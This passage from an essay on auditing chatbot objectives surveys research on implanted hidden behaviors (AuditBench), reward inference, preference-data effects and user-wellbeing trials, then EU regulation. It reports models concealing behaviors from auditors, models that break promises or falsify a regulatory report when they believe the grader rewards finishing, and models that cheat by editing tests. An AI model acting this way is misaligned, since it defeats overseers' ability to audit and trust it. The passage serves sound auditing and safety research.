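Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, β is the strength of the limit, and c(x) is a constant that we can't determine from the probabilities. Suppose training raises the probability of telling a lonely user "Keep talking to me" from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers that of "Call a friend" from 0.2 to 0.1. The reward for "Keep talking to me" is then higher than the reward for "Call a friend" by β ln 5, or about 1.6β. This is a difference in total reward, so we can't tell from it how much came from rewarding return visits and how much from rewarding warmth.

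Christian and colleagues checked a version of this formula by fine-tuning a small Gemma model to favor ten words related to authority. Their score, which gives little weight to words that neither model would use, recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. They then applied the score to Llama and Gemma models. In all 21 pairings, the implied reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". But nobody made Llama by training Gemma on that reward. The formula assigns a reward to almost any difference between two models, whether or not anyone trained for it.

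### Questioning a model or reading its internals

An outsider who has only the current model can question it and look for patterns. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors that the models rarely disclose when asked. Some of the behaviors resemble what an auditor might look for in B, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and steering conversations toward emotional attachment. Others are less similar, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

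An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every run with ten guesses, and another language model counted the run as a success if any guess captured the hidden behavior. The agent could always use ordinary chat, with or without an extra tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes openings of texts for the target to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
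| A second model sets up conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Changes to the target's internal activity, intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but they need more control over its input than a normal chat app gives. They also depend on the second model to write the inputs. When the agent had to write them itself, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

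One of the 14 behaviors was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, but when the target had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies and found the favoritism. Of the four models with this behavior, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on one and 15 of 16 on another.

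Tools that read a model's internals helped in some cases, but overall none matched the best tools that work without them. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's skepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and in 14 with a tool that describes the activity in words. With two of the tools that need no access to internals, it succeeded in 15.

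The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behavior. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A regulator wouldn't know which group a commercial model resembled.

Finding evidence was often easier than interpreting it. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The agent read summaries that described this behavior but mistook it for sycophancy. An auditor of B could similarly mistake its invitations to keep talking for ordinary warmth.

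Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems arise in ordinary training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern on models with about 1 billion parameters. The researchers used seven training methods to teach models harmless quirks, such as favoring Italian food, and matched how strongly each version showed its quirk. Four techniques for reading the models' internals gave very different results depending on the training method. The techniques often found less when the quirk was mixed into the model's normal preference training, which is more realistic, and usually found far less when the model had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

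The AuditBench models also may not all show their documented behaviors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them against an unmodified Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. A new fine-tuning method then worked on all seven, but they were the clearest cases. The 58.0% figure comes from larger Llama models, which showed their behaviors more than the original model did without the added training, so this screening doesn't directly lower it.

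Researchers who can modify a model can try to make it describe its own behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviors, then trained a single small add-on that makes each copy describe its behaviors. On AuditBench, an agent with this add-on succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested. The add-on works best on behaviors that a model acquired after the add-on was trained. For two behaviors, the share of answers that described them correctly fell from 22% to 8% and from 26% to 10% when the starting model already had them.

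AuditBench tests for behaviors that researchers implanted, so it can't show how well auditing tools would find a developer's commercial target. A model might foster attachment because its developer rewarded return visits or because raters liked affectionate answers, and the correct guess on AuditBench would be the same in either case.

The closest test of whether an objective can be found used a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered the model's objective. Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on with a reconstruction of that model. The add-on revealed 16 of the model's 52 separate habits, compared with two without it, but never produced a statement that the model was pursuing reward-model scores, the objective behind all of the habits.

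### Checkpoints and reward scores

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, start with much more. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and the reward for each reply. It translates the reward into a few objectives in plain words, building the list one objective at a time:

1. Find prompts where the current list predicts the rewards worst.
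2. Show a language model how the replies to those prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. Score the replies on each proposed objective, and choose the one that best explains the reward still unaccounted for.
4. Check that several other language models, standing in for human judges, score the objective similarly, and that the model's score on it follows a simple curve over training. Discard it if either check fails.
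5. Repeat until the list reaches the length the user chose.

Suppose B's reward gives 0.4 points for clarity and 0.6 for an invitation to return, and the method has found only clarity so far:

| Reply | Reward | Best prediction from clarity | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no invitation | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Clear, with invitation | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Unclear, with invitation | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
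| Unclear, no invitation | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Only the two replies with an invitation receive a higher reward than predicted. A language model that compared the four replies would probably propose the objective "invites the user to return", and adding it would explain the reward completely.

Chen and colleagues report that the method consistently captures more than 90% of reward behavior. To calculate this, they train one model on the discovered objectives and another on the true reward, then score both with the true reward:

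fit = average reward of the model trained on discovered objectives ÷ average reward of the model trained on the true reward

The figure is therefore a ratio of average scores. It doesn't mean that the list contains 90% of the objectives or explains 90% of the differences between replies. The formula also doesn't subtract the model's score before training. If training on the true reward raised the score from 0.8 to 1.0, and training on the discovered objectives raised it from 0.8 to 0.9, the fit would be 90%. Yet the discovered objectives would have produced only half of the improvement. Adding 9 points to every reward in this example would raise the fit to 99% without changing the training.

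Retraining is still a demanding test, and Obj-Disco passed it with two policy models, two training algorithms and several open reward models. Two simpler methods did worse, although one came close at times. The results from human participants were less clear. When shown examples chosen by Obj-Disco, participants picked the matching objective from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when shown random examples. In another study, participants chose which of four replies most resembled the original model's reply in behavior. They picked the reply from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, more often than any other.

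The method can also find objectives the developer didn't intend. Chen and colleagues applied it to an open reward model built to promote helpfulness. In one run, it gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear advice, 0.27 to longer answers, and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. It found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs. Using a list of 15 objectives that the researchers had written in advance found one in 44.1%, and asking a language model to guess from a sample never did. An auditor should therefore run the method several times. If the runs were independent, at least one of two would find a misaligned objective about 83% of the time.

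An outside auditor usually can't use Obj-Disco, because it requires reward scores and checkpoints that companies keep private. It also worked less well with only the first and last checkpoints. In a small comparison, that restricted version found seriously misaligned behavior in one of four trials, while the full method found it in three. Obj-Disco is more useful to a developer, or to an auditor the developer has already given access. They can use it to find out what a complicated reward encourages, but they need to have the reward already.

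### Olmo's open training record

The research institute Ai2 publishes the training record of its Olmo models, including checkpoints, training recipes and Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, used this record to trace unwanted behavior to individual examples.

The developers use direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predict the effects of this training in advance. They run the pairs through the model before this training and use a sparse autoencoder to see which features are more active in the preferred answers. For example, if features related to refusing are more active in the rejected answers, training should make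 refusals rarer.

The researchers checked the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci. Across the data as a whole, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed. For changes tied to particular types of prompt, they accounted for 58%. Some of those prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were harder to detect.

Bhalla and colleagues found that preference training improved general performance in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but unexpectedly made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. In many of the training pairs responsible for this, the prompt presented a dangerous request as fiction, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training also taught a model to include more links, almost all of them invented,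 when people asked for help with sensitive subjects.

Scores on general sycophancy tests barely moved after preference training, but the model had started to praise users who asked nonsensical or falsely profound questions about physics, which it had previously answered neutrally. Goodfire found the change because the preference pairs contained a cluster of such questions. A tester without access to the pairs would have had little reason to ask them.

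Changing the training data gives stronger evidence of cause than a correlation does, but it can't be done with a model's outputs alone. In Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution*, researchers flagged preference pairs that seemed to teach OLMo 2 7B to comply with certain harmful requests. Removing those pairs and retraining the model reduced the behavior by 63%, while swapping their preferred and rejected labels instead reduced it by 78%.

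Some behaviors specific to particular prompts were harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of them, and only invented links showed a statistically reliable reduction. After they filtered examples of one strange kind of fan fiction out of the preference data, the model still had some tendency to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage. An auditor given just the preference data would have seen only a small part of the cause.

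### Reward models examined directly

Many developers train a separate reward model, and an auditor who can query it can see which responses it scores highly without inferring this from another model's behavior. Christian and colleagues had ten leading open reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever and to others like it. For the models built on Gemma, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring words concerned relationships, such as love and harmony, and none concerned achievement or independence. For those built on Llama, an average of about 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement or independence.

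Researchers have done less work on how a reward model arrives at its score. *reward-lens* (2026) describes this kind of study as "almost non-existent", provides tools for it, and applies them to two open reward models. The last step in a reward model multiplies its internal state by a fixed list of weights to produce one number, so researchers can measure how much each part of the network raises or lowers that number.

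Fein and colleagues found that reward models can have opposite biases, so a feature that raises a response's score in one may lower it in another. They could remove some simple biases with a small correction to a model's internal state, but more complex ones were entangled with how the model scores quality.

A language model can predict a reward model's choices well without explaining them well. Language models that He and colleagues trained to explain three reward models predicted which answer would score higher in 82% to 92% of cases, but fewer than half of their explanations passed both matched-pair tests. If an auditor reported that a company's reward model favors answers that invite the user to return, the company could fairly ask for the results of such tests.

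### Recovering a reward and recovering a reason

Suppose researchers get each kind of access to B in turn. They could learn from paired outputs that training made B invite users to return more often. Questioning B might reveal situations in which it does this, such as late-night conversations with lonely users. Checkpoints and reward scores would let them estimate how much an invitation raised the reward. The data behind the reward would show that a reply was rewarded when the user came back the next day, and the researchers would then know the training objective.

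They might still miss part of the optimization target. If B's developer used return visits only to choose which candidate to release, the training record would contain no reward for them. The released version might still invite users back more often than its baseline, and a method that infers rewards would attribute the difference to training. None of these methods uses the test results of the rejected candidates.

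Even a complete reward can fit different reasons for choosing it. B's developer may believe that people return to an assistant that helps them, or may just want them to renew their subscriptions. Either reason would lead to the same code and data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Olmo's developers adjusted the preference data to favor shorter answers because preference data often makes models too wordy. Someone who knew only about the adjustment might suspect the developers of trying to save on computing.

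Developers can reward behavior without intending to. The pairs that taught Olmo models to comply with harmful requests did reward compliance, and a good method would report that correctly. But Goodfire's experiment with swapped labels suggests that many of those pairs had reversed labels. An auditor who inferred motive from the reward would conclude that the developers wanted this compliance, though they had probably never noticed they were rewarding it.

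A developer's reason for using a measure becomes important when the measure stops serving its purpose. If lonely users began to return more often and feel worse, a developer who valued return visits as a sign of usefulness would have grounds to drop the signal, while one who wanted renewals would have grounds to keep it. Until then, the two developers could have identical models and training records, and an auditor would need internal memos, launch decisions and staff interviews to tell them apart.

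## Does knowing the objective predict what the system will do to people?

A clean audit of the objective would be only weak evidence that a chatbot is good for its users. The audit covers what the developer tried to increase, but training may not produce a model that pursues this aim in new situations, and a model that does pursue it may not affect people as expected.

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that A's developer trains on usefulness reports collected after four weeks, uses them to choose releases, and surveys people who have left the app as well as those who stayed. An audit of the developer's objective could hardly produce a clearer result.

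### One objective, many models

A training objective doesn't completely determine the finished model. The order of the data and other random choices also matter, and a run produces one of many models that would score about equally well. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in 2020. They trained the same image classifiers and medical models repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The resulting models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out data but differed on stress tests, such as eye photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

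The same thing could happen to A. Suppose its developer runs identical training twice, and the two versions differ only in how well they help people who write in a second language, who make up 0.5% of users. This group's average usefulness report is 0.7 with one version and 0.3 with the other, which changes the overall average by 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002. With 10,000 survey answers per version and a standard deviation of 0.3, each average has a sampling error of 0.003, so the developer would probably not notice the difference. If the product has 1.2 billion weekly users, this group is six million people. Both versions would have the same reward code and data, so auditing the objective couldn't reveal the difference either.

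A model can also learn a goal that merely coincided with the reward during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a famous example from a video game. The designers rewarded a program for collecting a coin, which they always placed at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An audit of the reward would have found nothing wrong. Moving the coin around during training would help, but somebody first has to realize that its position matters.

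Most people who later report that one of A's answers was useful may also have felt reassured when they read it, so A could learn to reassure people. That would be harmless for a tenant with a good letter in hand, but it could be dangerous for someone ignoring chest pain. Training data that looks harmless can also change a model's behavior in unexpected ways.

### Pleasing the grader

Getting a high score is a goal that fits almost any reward. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its estimate of what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards the developer's aim, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that pursues that aim, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

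The same team's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. They did this instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or suspect a test. Half of the documents described a grader that favors one style of code, and the other half described users, or another authority, as preferring the opposite style. The researchers trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. None of the documents described how a model behaves, so there was no behavior to imitate.

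The measure compares how often the two copies use a given style f:

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't − rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap. Teaching a model only about the grader wouldn't work, because it might infer that users want the same thing and adopt the style for that reason.

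Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another in pairs, which took 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader, while the other gaps changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on simple programming problems but mixed on more realistic ones.

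They then replaced code style with honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

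| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behavior changed a lot when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, even though they also described the company's leadership as wanting the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

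The method had passed some checks on models with known preferences. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right preference each time. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The method also measured a larger average gap in the grader's favor for two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

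All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, and these checkpoints are not the publicly released o3. In an independent replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared Olmo 3 before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result is ambiguous, since the model may not seek reward or the documents may not have changed its beliefs effectively. The safest conclusion for now is that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but nobody knows how often it does.

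Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, reached a similar hypothesis.

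A much simpler calculation gives the intuition. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds spread evenly over K kinds of task. In each round, a general strategy (work out what the grader wants) and a narrow habit suited to that task both earn full reward, and each becomes 1% stronger. The general strategy gains in every round, but each habit gains only in its own 1,000/K rounds. The strategy's strength relative to a habit therefore grows by a factor of

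1.01^(1,000 − 1,000/K)

If the general strategy starts out a thousandth as strong as a habit, it stays that weak with one kind of training task. With two kinds, it ends up about a seventh as strong, and with ten, nearly eight times as strong. Real habits overlap, which would weaken the effect. But two developers could use the same reward formula and get different learned goals because one trained on more kinds of task. Auditors therefore have another reason to examine the training mixture, and a reason to test the finished model for reward-seeking.

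### Two weeks without AI

A model that does what its developer intended can still affect people in ways the objective doesn't cover. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning 306 to two weeks and 319 to a single day. They blocked access to more than thirty assistants.

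Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19). The two-week group also reported more support from other people and more frequent in-person contact. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state, broader psychological well-being or time spent working.

About 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity. About four in five had used AI for social purposes at some point, but relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations collected. Zhao and colleagues think AI displaces small everyday contacts, as when someone takes a question to ChatGPT instead of a colleague. In written answers, 7.7% of the two-week group said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked AI, while 42.3% noticed little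 or no change in their social lives. The effect was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent on it each day.

Participants knew that they had given up AI, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The control group's day without AI was meant to reduce this problem but can't have removed it. Two weeks after the experiment, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations. But 76% of the two-week group answered that survey, compared with 66% of the control group, so dropout may account for part of the difference.

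If the displacement is real, A has a problem that its survey can't detect. A tenant who gets a good letter from A has no reason to ask the neighbor who once fought the same landlord. The tenant will truthfully report that the help was useful and won't notice the missed conversation. A more useful assistant might displace more of these conversations, so improving the score could make the loss larger. But the trial compared AI with no AI, so it can't show whether B would be worse.

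### Warmth and attachment

A trial that varied the chatbot's behavior comes closer to comparing A with B. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation. Because the researchers set the behavior directly, the trial tests how it affects people regardless of how training produced it.

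At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Attachment to the warm versions grew, however. Their users were an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference increased over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

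B's developer would probably see a warm version do well in a short A/B test and have no reason to notice that people were enjoying it less. But A's measure might not help much either. Participants rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2). If reports after four weeks also showed no difference, a developer who maximized usefulness could end up with either version, and the choice would affect how attached people became.

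Conversations about emotional and personal subjects also raised reliance on the chatbot, by 8.6 points compared with conversations about politics, while warmth raised it by 2.7. Kirk and colleagues assigned the subjects at random, so the difference isn't just due to lonely people choosing personal subjects. A model trained on one objective can therefore have different effects in a homework app and a companionship app.

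Other trials have found less. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. But with about 92 people per group, a simple comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is 0.41 standard deviations or larger. It would usually miss an effect the size of the one in Zhao's trial.

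The trial of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT was limited in a different way, because every participant used a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the trial compared text with two styles of voice, and personal tasks with other kinds. Guingrich and Graziano point out that changes in loneliness over the month could therefore have reflected trends in the wider population. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because people interact less with other people. This fits the displacement explanation, but such a prediction is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial.

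### Flattery and judgment

The evidence on sycophancy is more consistent. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read a hypothetical dispute and then an AI response that either took their side or agreed with what most people thought. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the flattering version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but more willing to use the chatbot again. The experiments measured stated intentions and didn't check whether participants later apologized.

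The effect may extend to people's closest relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers five preregistered studies, one of them three weeks long, with 3,075 participants. It attributes the effect to the chatbot's effortless understanding, which raises the standard to which people hold friends and family, who are also the people most likely to correct a flattering chatbot's advice.

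Ordinary chatbots don't necessarily have the same effect on judgment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants made decisions with or without a short chat. Among people who initially leaned toward one of the two options, an ordinary chatbot lowered confidence in that leaning by 0.065 on the study's scale, while a sycophantic one raised it by 0.066. Among people who leaned the other way, the ordinary chatbot made no difference and the sycophantic one strengthened their leaning, though that result was only marginally significant.

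Knowing the objective helps somewhat in predicting what the system will do to people. Earlier experiments found that rewarding approval tends to increase flattery, and flattery tends to make people surer of themselves. An auditor who found that the objective gave heavy weight to thumbs-up ratings would therefore have good reason to expect this harm. It is much less certain that rewarding return visits leads to loneliness, because nobody has tested the whole chain.

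Weak links also compound. Suppose that, across many chatbots, the weight on return visits has a correlation of 0.7 with how often the chatbot invites users to keep talking, and that these invitations have a correlation of 0.3 with changes in loneliness. If the weight affects loneliness only through the invitations, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between the weight and loneliness is

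0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

The weight would then account for about 4% (0.21²) of the variation in loneliness effects between chatbots. These correlations are invented, but even two fairly respectable ones give a poor basis for predicting what a particular product will do.

### Three kinds of evidence

Testing outputs, auditing objectives and measuring outcomes have different blind spots:

| | Output tests | Objective audits | Outcome measurement |
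|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect | Bad replies to the kinds of prompt tested | A risky target, or one that conflicts with the developer's statements | Changes in the people studied, including ones nobody intended |
| Often miss | Harm that no single reply reveals | Goals the model learned by accident, and side effects of a good target | Rare harms, and anything nobody measured |
| How early | Before release | Before training, once the reward and launch rules exist | Weeks or months after people start using the system |
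| Cost | Low, once someone has written the prompts | Very roughly 30 to 65 weeks of one person's work, plus access to records | Hundreds or thousands of participants, plus staff |
| Ways to game them | Train on similar prompts, or release a model that recognizes tests | Keep the real measure out of the records, or switch to a substitute | Run a short or small trial, or choose an outcome that rarely changes |

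The OpenAI and MIT trial paid each participant $100. At that rate, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between A and B, with about 1,570 people per group, would cost $314,000 in payments. But the difference between A and B may be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI. Detecting 0.05 would take four times as many people and about $1.26 million, although measuring each person several times would reduce both figures. These sums are much easier to afford for a company that already runs A/B tests on millions of users than for a university, and the company could add a few survey questions and follow the groups for longer.

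Developers can also game outcome measurement by running a small trial. If a product worsened loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, a trial with 92 people per group would have about a 90% chance of producing no significant result, and the developer could then announce that the trial had found no harm. A regulator could prevent this by asking developers to rule out harm above a stated size, which an undersized trial can't do.

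### Would it be enough to regulate outcomes?

If objectives predict effects so poorly, a regulator might reasonably ignore them and hold companies to results. People suffer from what a chatbot does to them, whatever its developer intended. An outcome rule would cover goals a model learned by accident and side effects of well-meant targets, which an audit of A would miss. Developers could choose their own methods, and B's developer could pursue return visits if users were no worse off. Companies couldn't avoid the rule by renaming a metric, and the regulator wouldn't have to read reward code.

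This is a strong case, and I think it is right about what should count as the final test of a product.

The difficulties are mostly practical, and the most obvious is timing. GPT-4o received a major update about every ten weeks. At that pace, a trial with four weeks of use and a follow-up survey would barely finish before the next version arrived, and millions of people would already have used the version being tested. Some effects may also outlast the update that caused them, as the feed experiment on X suggested. A company could keep a small random group of users on an older version for several months, which would show the combined effect of several updates but not which one was responsible.

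Rare harms are harder to detect. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 1,570 people would contain about one such user, and a trial with groups of that size could miss a doubling of the rate. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 34,000 people per group. OpenAI could reach that number using its own conversation logs, but outsiders running a paid trial could not.

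An outcome rule also requires someone to decide what to measure, and the objective is a good guide. A reward for return visits suggests measuring dependence and time spent with friends, while a reward for approval suggests testing whether users make worse decisions. A regulator who doesn't know the objective might measure general well-being, which didn't change detectably in Zhao's trial, and overlook loneliness, which did.

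Finally, if an outcome decides whether a company may release a product, it becomes a launch metric and therefore part of the company's optimization target. If the outcome is measured with a loneliness questionnaire, a developer could select the version whose users give the best answers, even if the chatbot has only taught them to describe their evenings with it as company. Checking for this would require examining how the developer used the questionnaire in training and in choosing releases.

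## Who can demand this evidence, and how can it be checked?

An outsider needs the developer's records to check how the developer used a measure. In the European Union, a regulator can already demand a written statement of what a model optimizes for. In the United States, outsiders depend mostly on lawsuits and companies' consent. Whoever obtains such a statement then has to check whether it is true. The available methods can test parts of a training run, but not how the developer chose which model to release.

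### The objective in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation. Under *Annex XI*, this documentation must cover the key design choices in training, the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

The duty began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it, including through fines, since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of open-source models may be exempt, unless the law considers the model powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

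Few people will read the answers. Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models' *Transparency Chapter* includes a documentation form. Its field on optimization is only for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities, not for companies that build products on the model. The AI Office has to request the information, state a legal basis and purpose, and request only what is strictly necessary. It must then keep trade secrets confidential. The code encourages companies to publish some of their documentation but doesn't require it.

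The answers may also be vague. The form recommends about 400 words for the whole training process, including the objective, and another 200 for the reasons behind key choices. In its sample answer, a company first trains a model to predict the next word and then trains it on human preferences to "align the model with human values and make it more useful". The developers of assistants A and B could both submit that sentence in good faith. The form has no field for reward weights or for the metrics that decide a launch. But companies must update their answers and keep the old versions for ten years after the model reaches the market, so a regulator could see whether the stated objective had changed.

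The phrase "what the model is designed to optimise for" in Annex XI may or may not cover launch metrics. A company could argue that it means only the training objective. A regulator could reply that someone who builds ten candidates and releases the one with the highest return rate has designed the product to bring people back. The AI Office may not need to win this argument, because companies that sign the code also promise to supply any additional information the office needs for its tasks. According to 高 (2026), in the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the office can also evaluate models, demand access to them, order corrective measures, and receive confidential reports from whistleblowers.

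The AI Office has begun to use these powers, but as far as anyone outside knows, it hasn't asked about objectives. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports that they went to more than 30 providers and concerned either safety and security or copyright and transparency. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The requests aren't public, so one of them might include a question about optimization.

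### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU can also reach chatbots through the Digital Services Act, its law on online services. The act's *Article 34* (2022) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks their design and algorithms create for society. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) gives the threshold as 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the additional duties apply by January 2027.

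| Articles | Duty | Does it cover ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Publish the main parameters of recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance | No, only platforms |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks every year and reduce them | Yes |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Yes |
| 38 | Offer a version of any recommender system that doesn't profile the user | Yes |
| 40 | Explain algorithms to regulators and give data to approved researchers | Yes |

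Article 27 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to making a company publish the weights it gives different criteria. It requires the terms and conditions to include the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". But this duty doesn't extend to search engines, as the law firm Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* points out. By classifying ChatGPT as a search engine, the Commission brought it under the strictest part of the law but left it outside this rule.

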